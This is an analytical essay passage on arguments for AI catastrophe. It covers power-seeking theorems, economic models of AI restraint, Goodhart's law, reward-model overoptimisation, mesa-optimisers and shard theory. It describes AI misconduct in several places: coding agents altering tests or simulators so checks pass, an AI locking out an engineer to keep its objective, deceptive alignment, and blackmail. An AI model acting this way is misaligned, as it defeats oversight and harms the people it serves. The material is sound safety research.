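The philosopher Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. According to Tarsney, Gallow objects that some definitions of power make the claim trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, it is useful by definition. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but have consequences. An agent that expects more utility from a powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it, and the results give a single explanation that covers survival, information and resources.

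Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports another argument from Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. Gallow argues that disempowering people could close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. However, people can also close an AI's options, for instance by switching it off. Which effect is larger depends on what the AI wants and on what people would do if it left them alone.

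Tarsney leaves this question open too, and shows that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad's main objection to the argument for catastrophe is that even if certain means would help AIs achieve their goals, it doesn't follow that AIs would pursue them, let alone to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

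A defender can reply that those values are part of Thorstad's utility function, and that the danger comes from AIs whose objectives leave them out or give them too little weight. The case for catastrophe then depends on how badly an AI's objective departs from human values, which no theorem about power can establish. Thorstad thinks an extreme departure is less likely in systems that understand human values. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its refusal is evidence that it can recognise the right answer, but weaker evidence of how an AI would act over a long task with real resources at stake.

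He also challenges the counting in Turner and colleagues' theorems. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. In the simple case above, let Dreamland have nine states while the other action still keeps three end states open. If all twelve utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4, so the odds now favour the harmless choice even though nothing outside Dreamland has changed.

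If this worked, engineers could make an AI safe by adding states to Dreamland. A sophisticated agent would more plausibly regard all nine states as much the same, in which case their number doesn't help us predict its choice. Thorstad argues that the number of states outside shutdown may be equally unhelpful. The best reply is that the states outside shutdown, unlike those in Dreamland, differ in ways that are likely to matter to an agent with objectives about the world, such as whether a forest survives. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what AIs will want, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need so few assumptions of that kind.

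Thorstad also argues that counting the ways rewards could be reassigned does not show which objectives an agent is likely to have. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If his options were helping her, robbery, blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values among the four would favour a crime. But he was never likely to end up with most of those values, so adding crimes to his options barely changes the chance that he will commit one. Likewise, an AI's likely objectives depend on how it learns and what it learns from.

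The results can still describe a default that training has to overcome. Tarsney points out that before deploying an AI, people would need to be very confident that training had removed any tendency to seek power, and that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent still had the tendency would be alarming. The theorems don't show how hard the tendency is to remove.

### Whether an agent would protect its objective

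Turner and colleagues hold the reward function fixed, and Tarsney assumes that agents are certain their utilities won't change, so neither result tests the claim that an AI would stop people from altering its objective. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute that claim in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because once the goal is gone, the agent no longer has a reason to serve it.

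The best reply is that an expected-utility maximiser judges each action by the utility function it has when it acts. Suppose the forest AI can either let an engineer rewrite its objective or lock her out. It still values the forest when it chooses, and it expects less forest if it lets her in. Its future values matter to it only through their effect on the trees. However, a system could be good at finding means to its current goals without judging changes to those goals in this way. The objection is therefore much stronger against the idea that intelligence alone would make an AI protect its objective than against a forecast about a system already known to maximise a fixed function of outcomes.

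### Why a misaligned maximiser might hold back

Some economists accept that an AI might want resources and give no weight to human welfare, but doubt that it would take everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an artificial superintelligence that needs zinc, which people own. While people are strong enough to punish theft, the AI will trade if the punishment would leave it worse off than trading. The threat works only if people would lose less by punishing the AI than by putting up with the theft.

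Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If people can move their production to the territory of a rival AI, taking too much will drive them away. If they can't leave, taking too much will still leave them with less reason to produce. Thompson borrows this last idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the output of his subjects. In either case the AI does better to take only part of the output if

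δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Here S is what the AI gains by taking everything now, *s* is what it gets in each later period if it does so, and T is what it gets in every period if it takes only a share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI will take only a share if δ is at least 60/90, or 2/3. With δ at 0.9, taking a share in every period is worth 400 in total and taking everything is worth 190. With δ at 0.5, the totals are 80 and 110, so the AI takes everything.

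Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects people or rivals to disable it has less reason to wait. If the chance of being disabled is 40% in each period, its effective δ can't be above 0.6, which is too low for it to wait in this example. Taking everything might also remove the threat of being disabled.

The argument depends even more on how much the AI needs people. Thompson assumes that *s* is lower than T because people produce less after the AI robs them. Suppose instead that the AI can put its own machines on the land it seizes, so that *s* is 50. With δ at 0.9, taking everything is worth 550 and taking a share is worth 400, and the gap is wider if the AI is more patient.

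Thompson's answer is comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at producing zinc, its attention may be worth more elsewhere, so it gains by leaving the zinc to them. But it could leave the zinc to simple machines instead. People also need land, food and energy, so the AI gains by keeping them only if they yield more than it could get by using those resources another way. For an AI that doesn't need human output, Thompson suggests that people might pay it to limit the harm it causes, but they would need to have something it wants and couldn't just take.

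In his bleakest case, the AI deals with people only once and steals any surplus they have produced. People therefore produce only enough to live on, and the AI can get more only by paying in advance. It does so if β ≥ I/E, where E is its gain from trade, I is its gain from ignoring people, and β is its discount factor over the wait for delivery. If E is 30 and I is 20, β must be at least 2/3. This works because the AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it doesn't protect people if the AI wants things that already exist, such as land and metal ore.

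Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people with no credible sanctions and no exit. But the case of the self-sufficient AI shows that impatience isn't necessary. Even where his conditions for restraint hold, people may lose control of their future. He accepts that the same reasoning could lead a slave-owner to provide food and healthcare because healthy slaves produce more.

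Gans, also an economist, argues that the AI is restrained by its own difficulty in controlling other AIs. He uses a "jungle" model, in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have. An AI that is stronger than everyone takes all resources if more resources always help its objective. An AI that starts weak and has to spend resources to become stronger still ends up taking everything if each increase in strength gains it more resources than it uses, and if it can supply every step from what it has already taken.

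Gans further assumes that an AI can improve itself only by activating other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would want power for itself, would become stronger than the AI that activated it, and would keep whatever it took. In Gans's model, a paperclip-making AI that understood this would never activate the specialist, because it would want to keep its resources for paperclips.

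Gans (2018) gives a less technical version of the argument in *AI and the paperclip problem*, and says that the argument may fail if an AI can improve itself directly or solve the control problem with complete confidence. Even a partial solution could be enough, because an AI that expected people to shut it down might accept a 30% risk of losing control of a specialist, just as an AI that gains little from cooperation might gamble on seizing power. An AI might also avoid the control problem by running copies of itself with the same objective, or by gaining influence through money and persuasion without building a specialist.

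Gans's argument is strongest for an AI that can't check what its successors will want, since it would face the same difficulty as its designers. The argument doesn't apply when a person deliberately builds an AI to acquire power, which Gans considers the greater risk.

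## How maximising an incomplete objective does harm

An AI with power over people does harm if its objective gives it reason to use that power against what they value. Even if it pushes variables left out of its objective to extremes, as Russell expects, the harm could be modest or disastrous, depending on what is left out and how hard the system optimises.

The general problem has a name from economics. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in work on British monetary policy. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists four variants, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. School exams can illustrate all of them:

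- Regressional: scores reflect luck as well as learning, so the pupils with the best scores have usually learned less than their scores suggest.
- Extremal: pupils who practise a little for the exam may also learn more, but pupils who do nothing else may not.
- Causal: lenient marking raises scores without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: teachers whose pay depends on the scores may correct their pupils' answers.

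If scores differ from the real target only through luck, choosing the top scorers does little damage, because they are still better than average. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that none of these mechanisms makes every proxy harmful, and that stronger optimisation doesn't always make the real target worse. Anyone forecasting disaster therefore needs to explain why a flawed objective would lead to large losses.

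### Competition for shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but a physical limit forces trade-offs between them. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes and pursues it as far as the limit allows.

The example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This is the same as dividing 100 units of attention among the four and valuing each at the square root of its share.

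An even split gives a total of 4 × √25 = 20. If the designers leave out well-being, the system divides the attention among the other three, and the total falls 13% to 3 × √33.3, or about 17.3. If they also leave out diversity, the total is 2 × √50, or about 14.1.

The objective may seem to work at first. Suppose revenue starts with 4 units of attention, quality with 16, and diversity and well-being with 40 each, for a total value of 18.6. Moving some attention to revenue and quality adds more value than it removes, and the total can rise as high as 20. If the system keeps moving attention, the total drops to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the objective includes.

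Now suppose that each attribute is worth the natural logarithm of its share. An even split gives a total of 4 × ln 25, or about 12.9. If well-being gets one unit and the others get 33 each, the total is 10.5. The total falls to 3.6 if well-being gets a thousandth of a unit, and to −3.3 if it gets a millionth. The system can always improve its score by taking some of what well-being has left, so the loss has no limit.

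Extra attention brings diminishing returns in both cases. With square roots, an omitted attribute that gets no attention is worth 0, only 5 less than in the even split, but with logarithms its value falls without limit as its attention approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version under two conditions. Roughly, the first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level, however low. This holds whatever optimisation method the robot uses and whichever attributes the designers included.

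Leaving something out of the objective is therefore not enough to cause catastrophe. People could probably tolerate very little diversity in recommended videos, but King Midas, the opening example in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, wished for gold without mentioning food and starved. An externality such as river pollution could resemble either case, depending on whether the people downstream have other water.

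The model also assumes that more of one attribute always leaves less room for the others. But some attributes left out of the objective help to increase the ones in it. A factory manager who cares only about output still has a reason to keep workers healthy enough to work. The argument is most worrying for things that people need but that don't help the optimiser achieve its objective.

### Omission and underweighting

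Economists had a closely related result long before. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. They suppose that an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, and that the system gives each dimension *i* a weight of

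- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*w* if it doesn't

Here *w* is the weight the designers want, *r* is the weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than the designers' own aims, drives the system's behaviour. They prove that the system will put too little effort into whatever the evaluation misses, and conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of such systems that designers can't simply fix.

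The distortion may still be small. Suppose *r* and *w* are 1 throughout. In the square-root example with λ = 1/2, the system gives the unmeasured attribute 7.7 of the 100 units, for a total of 19.4 out of a possible 20. With logarithms, an attribute given only 1% of its correct weight still gets a third of a unit. The total is then 9.4, compared with 12.9 for an even split, and further optimisation doesn't lower it. The loss can be unlimited only if the objective gives the attribute no weight at all.

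Wang and Huang expect evaluations to miss more as AIs gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these dimensions. But a single test of the finished work may detect faults in many interactions at once, which would slow the decline in coverage.

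### Correcting the objective along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing the attributes that its objective omits, so that any improvement in its score is a real improvement. This is difficult because designers would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they all are.

Their other remedy is to update the objective regularly. Even this may fail if the robot can waste resources, because the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone intervened. In the worst case, the designers can do no better than switch it off immediately. But if the robot reduces one attribute only as much as it needs to in order to increase another, the designers can make progress by always telling it to increase the attributes where a little more would currently help most.

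Combining the remedies leads to the best outcome. Suppose the designers of the recommender can specify only two attributes at a time, and the system leaves the other two unchanged. They start with revenue, at 4 units, and diversity, at 40, and the system brings both to 22. They then specify quality, at 16, and well-being, at 40, and the system brings both to 28. In each of two more rounds, they pair an attribute at 22 with one at 28, so all four end at 25.

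Updating the robot's objective works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and doesn't interfere with their corrections. A maximiser of a fixed objective would have a reason to interfere, so designers would first need to build a system that accepts new objectives.

### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies consequentialist objectives, which judge an AI only by outcomes. The alternative is to judge its actions directly, for example by how closely they match what a person would do. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. But they also leave the AI free to use methods the designer would never have considered.

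Marklund and colleagues argue that the danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that competently maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, which may look nothing like the present world. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between these two cases.

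One illustration is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, much as coding agents have reportedly modified unit tests to improve their benchmark scores. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

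The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information about people's values that an objective must carry to avoid catastrophe on average:

information ≥ D/*p*

where

D = *t* log₂(*t*/*b*) + (1 − *t*) log₂((1 − *t*)/(1 − *b*))

Values lie between −1 and 1, and *t* is the threshold for catastrophe. The baseline term *b* is the average value from competently pursuing the best objective chosen without knowledge of people's values, plus half the standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability *p* is the highest of these averages.

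If *t* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. The objective must then carry at least 2.3 million bits if *p* is one in a million, and at least 2.3 trillion bits if *p* is one in a trillion.

The smaller figure is about 290 kilobytes, less than the plain text of a long novel. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a company could meet this minimum with a few million comparisons. The larger figure is about 290 gigabytes, or roughly 290 choices from each of 8 billion people. A reward model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each couldn't store that much, because it has room for only about 140 gigabytes. Designers can also learn about people's values from books and other writing, but the objective must still have room for what they learn.

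The bound divides by *p* because the designers must fix the objective before they know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose every outcome has one of a million labels, and only the outcomes with one randomly chosen label turn out to be possible. The AI will choose the possible outcome that its objective ranks highest. To be safe on average, the objective must rank an acceptable outcome highest for a large share of the labels, and each label requires separate information. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists many safe outcomes in case most of them prove impossible.

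For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The first figure is questionable because an outcome that takes terabytes to describe in full may take far less information to identify as safe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, for example, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare among the possible ones. That could be true of random arrangements of matter, but nobody has measured how rare safe outcomes are, or measured *p*.

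### What the bound assumes

The theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of the value of every other, so learning that a blackout on Monday is bad would give no information about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. People, and the models trained on their judgements, generalise much better than that.

Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem. They group outcomes into cells and assume that every outcome in a cell has the same value, while different cells are independent. The AI can therefore learn about a whole cell from one example. The same bound applies, except that *p* becomes the chance of reaching at least one outcome in a cell. They then argue that generalising may not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be possible or impossible together. If they always are, *p* doesn't change.

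The answer depends on that last assumption. If a cell instead contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, and the lower bound falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than 4. Real outcomes are probably somewhere between these extremes. A grid could run safely all year in countless ways that differ only in the details of its logs, and ruling out one would hardly rule out the rest. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment of generalisation is extreme and leave a fuller one to later work.

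The AI in the theorem also knows exactly how its actions lead to outcomes and finds the best action for its objective. A weaker AI might miss the strange outcomes in which the objective fails. The objective in the theorem is fixed, whereas real designers can watch the AI, answer its questions and revise its instructions. Marklund and colleagues think such continual learning could reduce how much a designer must specify in advance, but they don't prove that it would prevent catastrophe.

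Marklund and colleagues describe their results as applying to any objective that modern AI companies produce. However, companies usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a system isn't explicitly optimising an outcome-based objective after training, and they leave open whether it behaves as if it were. The theorem is therefore a warning about competent maximisers of fixed objectives, but it doesn't establish that training produces them.

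### Limiting optimisation

A flawed objective can still be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They consider an agent that starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies and maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (KL divergence from the starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and λ sets the strength of optimisation. At λ = 0 the agent keeps its harmless starting behaviour. As λ grows, the agent increasingly favours behaviour with a high proxy score.

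A small move in that direction helps if, among ordinary policies, those with higher proxy scores also tend to be somewhat better. The agent gets some benefit from this correlation without seeking out the extremes where it no longer holds. According to the theorem, some proxy and some value of λ do better than the uninformed starting point, however little information the designers can convey, provided that some of the starting policies may turn out better than others. The theorem gives no method for finding that proxy or that λ, and the gain may be tiny.

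Limiting the number of options a system chooses from also provides some protection. Suppose that one response in a million from an ordinary language model would be catastrophic. If a system draws 100 responses and uses the one with the highest score, the chance that it uses a catastrophic response is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, no matter how badly the scoring works. But if it makes 10,000 such choices, the average number of catastrophes could be as high as one. The protection also depends on the original model being safe, which is harder to establish for long sequences of actions than for single responses.

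### Experiments with reward models

The best evidence on how proxies fail when they are strongly optimised comes from training language models. Companies often collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then use the reward model as a proxy for what people want, and train the language model to score well on it.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising a proxy reward affects the reward it stands in for. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised against the proxies. As optimisation increased, the gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and then fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines with direct preference optimisation,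 which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the highest achievable gain grows roughly with

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Extra optimisation stops helping once K exceeds about log M, because the comparisons contain too little information to direct it. Extra data also has sharply diminishing returns. If every response in the data is relevant to every prompt, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%.

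They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, let the proxy choose among different numbers of them, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained 57.1%, so those results barely distinguish log M from its square root. The larger proxies supported the square root more clearly. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels.

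In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gain can level off without falling. Their proxy gives each response its correct expected value given the data, so the average proxy reward always equals the average true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues found requires a further cause, such as a proxy that systematically overrates unusual responses. Designers can reduce this kind of error by averaging several reward models or by giving low scores to responses whose proxy reward is uncertain.

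These experiments show that continuing to optimise a learned proxy can undo some of the earlier gains. They don't test whether it can cause a catastrophe, since the worst result is a poor piece of text. Both studies also used another model as the judge. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without retraining the language model that wrote them.

### Whether disaster is the default

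Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that these problems justify a limit on how far companies optimise general-purpose AI. They first note that training never makes a model satisfy its objective perfectly, because the model can't represent every possible function, its data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best parameters. The objective also fails to capture everything the developers want. So there is always a gap between what a trained system does and what its developers intended.

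To work out how optimisation affects this gap, they use mathematical results by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, Lê-Nguyên Hoang and Adrien Majka, which treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the highest scores go mostly to good outcomes. If extreme errors are more common, optimisation can become useless or harmful.

Suppose a computer grades essays accurately from 1 to 10, but gives one essay in 1,000, at random, a bonus of up to 1,000 points. If we take the best of 10 essays, the chance that any has a bonus is about 1%, so we usually get a good essay. If we take the best of 10,000, a bonus almost certainly decides the winner, and we get an essay of roughly average quality. Choosing from more essays has made the result worse, but not worse than picking an essay at random.

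If a score's errors are unrelated to quality, picking the highest-scoring option does no worse on average than picking at random. For optimisation to be harmful, large overestimates must tend to occur where the true value is low, for instance if a grader gives bonus points to essays that contain dangerous advice. Competition for resources can create this connection, because a system then gets its highest scores by taking resources from whatever the score omits.

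Maier and colleagues argue that harmful optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since human preferences are complex and the error can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This concern is reasonable for a system that can act widely in the world. But the mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions. Even if an error is certain to exist, it may be small, and not knowing which kind of error a system has isn't evidence that it has the worst kind.

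Maier and colleagues' first point also weakens the rest of their argument. If training doesn't produce a model that maximises its objective, we can't assume that the model will search for the outcomes where that objective is most wrong. It may have learned some other harmful goal, but showing this requires separate evidence. To get from a faulty objective to a loss of control, they then rely on the claim that capable agents will pursue power, so the doubts about that claim also apply to their conclusion.

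The limit they propose could mean stopping training early or restricting the model's size. They argue that developers need a limit because nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. For the same reason, nobody can tell where to set the limit or how large a safety margin to leave. Where people can judge the results and reverse mistakes, developers can increase optimisation gradually and stop when real performance falls. The case for a limit set in advance is much stronger for systems whose mistakes people couldn't detect in time or undo.

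## Whether training produces a maximiser, and the rival models

Maier and colleagues point out that training never produces a perfect maximiser, but that doesn't settle what it does produce. Engineers don't usually write a search for good outcomes into a neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters, step by step, in whatever direction improves its score. The finished network might still contain such a search, or it might contain a collection of habits or a mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from its score alone.

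### How training could produce a search

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network a "mesa-optimiser" if it itself searches for high-scoring actions. Training can produce one without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever scores well, and on some tasks searching scores well. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but chess has far too many positions for that, so strong chess programs search through possible future moves.

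A toy model shows why variety favours search. Suppose a network faces N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Building a search that supplies *x* bits each time the network runs uses up *f*(*x*) of the total, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

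(P − *f*(*x*))/N + *x*

Suppose P is 1,000, each bit of search takes 20 bits of training, and the hardware limits *x* to 30. With 10 kinds of situation, the network gets 100 bits per situation from habits alone and only 70 if it learns the full search. With 100 kinds, it gets 10 bits per situation from habits alone and 34 with the full search, because it can use the same search in all of them.

A bias towards simple networks can also favour search, because a program that finds a path through any maze may be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Other pressures favour habits. A penalty on running time discourages search, and training by small improvements may never find a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place.

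Hubinger and colleagues admit that the toy model makes questionable assumptions. In practice, a habit that works in one situation often helps in another, which weakens the case for search. On the other hand, the paper dates from 2019, when developers typically used far more computation to train a network than to run it. Language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they act do much more of their computation at run time.

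A network can learn to search without having a fixed objective. A route planner, for example, searches for a route to whatever destination its user enters. To be the maximiser in the argument for AI risk, a network must also evaluate its plans by the same standard across situations.

### Objectives that differ from the reward

Even if a network does learn a fixed objective, it could be the wrong one. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent would earn the same reward whether it learned to reach the door or to reach something red. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and red boxes, it may skilfully navigate to a box. Researchers have produced a similar failure in a video game, where an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

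Developers can often correct such mistakes with more varied training, for example by adding blue doors and red boxes, but one wrong objective is harder to remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that aims at whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, will reward. Such a model behaves well wherever the grader is right and still scores well where the grader is wrong, so extra training examples give no signal against its objective.

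Hubinger and colleagues describe a related possibility called deceptive alignment, in which a network with some unrelated objective behaves well in training to protect that objective from change. The network would have to understand that it is in training and care about what happens afterwards, so the scenario assumes much of what the argument for AI risk needs to establish.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has disputed since 2022 that reinforcement learning makes reward the trained system's objective, a view some writers have treated as obvious. In the methods he discusses, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it notice the litter and reach for the bin. Training strengthens plans to obtain reward only if the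 robot was already acting on such plans.

Language models now often cheat on programming tasks by writing in the answers that the tests check for. Turner (2025) argues in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that these models are finding unintended solutions, which is different from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. But he withdraws an earlier argument, which assumed that a system would acquire other goals before it learned what reward was, much as people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen plans that aim at it. Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to happen spontaneously.

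One reader objected that the distinction rarely matters in practice, because a model that does whatever would score well could behave almost exactly like one that wants the score itself, especially after deployment, when there may be no reward signal left to tamper with. But the distinction matters for prevention. Developers would prevent tampering by securing the computer that records the reward, and unintended solutions by improving the tests. Højmark and colleagues also found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training became more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences as training continued. Turner is right that reward doesn't become the objective by definition, but something close to it may still become an objective in practice.

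### Many partial drives

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, extended this account of reward into shard theory. It holds that training leaves a system with many values, each of which influences decisions in situations like the ones that strengthened it. A cleaning robot might value clear floors when it sees litter and slow movement when it sees a child. If the robot fails, it is probably because a value is active when it shouldn't be or inactive when it should be. It might move too fast around a child whose costume it doesn't recognise. It wouldn't try to cover the planet with clean floors unless the value for clean floors dominated its decisions in every situation.

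Grace's pseudo-agents are defined by their behaviour, so they could result from many kinds of learning. Her simplest example is a robot that could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It never compares possible futures, so it would have no reason to look for another way into a locked room or to make itself more consistent. More sophisticated pseudo-agents might forecast sales and plan strategy for a supermarket chain without seeking control of everything that affects its profits, because their training didn't shape them to do so.

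The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen makes a broader case against the maximiser model in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that natural selection gave organisms internal mechanisms that reject harmful actions before those actions can kill them. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. Pain, fear and social norms guard against other dangers, and nothing adds them up into a single utility. An animal may overrule its fear, then give in to it a moment later when a twig cracks. Heylighen considers this inconsistency useful, because each drive restrains the extremes that another would favour.

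Heylighen also argues that real-world utility maximisation is impossible to compute. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, chess has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, and the world outside the board has far more possibilities. In his view, an intelligent agent needs values to tell it what is relevant before it deliberates. He concludes that a system that judged everything by its effect on paperclips would face a hopeless search, and so could never carry out the plans people fear.

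The number is right for an exhaustive search, but chess programs beat the best human players without one. They skip most sequences and estimate how promising a position is, with winning as their single objective. A paperclip maker could also learn which plans are worth considering. Heylighen's argument therefore rules out perfect maximisation, which few defenders of the argument for AI risk expect, but not a dangerous approximation of it.

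Mixed values don't guarantee safety either. Humans have mixed values and have still taken most of the planet's best land from other species. Heylighen attributes the human desire for power to competition under natural selection, whereas companies select AI systems for being useful to people. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will have an inborn desire to dominate. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, since an agent could seek power simply because power helps it finish its task.

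Heylighen himself describes something similar on a small scale. He expects AI to fail by flattering people with unhealthy beliefs, by helping criminals, or by taking unethical steps for well-meaning users. For example, an AI might look for material to blackmail a user's boss in order to save the user's job. He thinks developers can prevent obvious cases like this one. But blackmail here is an instrumental goal that harms someone else, and an AI could pursue it without a survival instinct or a single utility function.

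### Services and characters

If training on varied tasks makes a network more likely to learn search, developers could train many narrow systems instead. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that a large collection of specialised services could provide general abilities without a single general agent. If a translation service is scored on one document at a time, resisting being switched off would do little to improve its score. On this model, the likely failures are a faulty service, deliberate misuse, and services that work separately but work badly together.

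The toy model also shows a possible drawback of this. Suppose a company replaces the network that faces 100 kinds of situation with ten services that face 10 kinds each, and spends 1,000 bits on training each service. Each service gets 100 bits per situation and does best without search. If the company instead spent the same 10,000 bits on one general network, that network would get (10,000 − 600)/100 + 30 = 124 bits per situation, because it would need to spend the 600 bits for search only once. Services could therefore be safer and still lose to general systems in the market.

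Many of the leading AI systems are general-purpose models. This is evidence against the forecast that AI will take the form of separate, specialised services, but not against building such services as a precaution. Customers may also connect services into something more like an agent. For example, a program that used them to run a business for a year would have to compare plans and recover from setbacks, even if no single service could do either.

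Another rival treats a language model as a predictor that plays characters. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in text that people wrote. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes this as reducing the model's average surprise, where surprise is −log *s*(*x*) and *s*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a text *x*. The texts are fixed, so the model can improve only by predicting them better, not by changing the world. It must learn to continue both a nurse's diary and a murderer's confession. On this view, any goals belong to the character the model is playing, so the main danger is that a prompt or a turn in the conversation will bring out a harmful character.

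Heylighen uses this picture to argue that language models give ethical answers by default. Few writers approve of murder, so a model will probably complete "Killing innocent people is" with a condemnation. That is plausible for this sentence, but crime novels contain many characters who plan murders, and a good predictor must continue those passages too.

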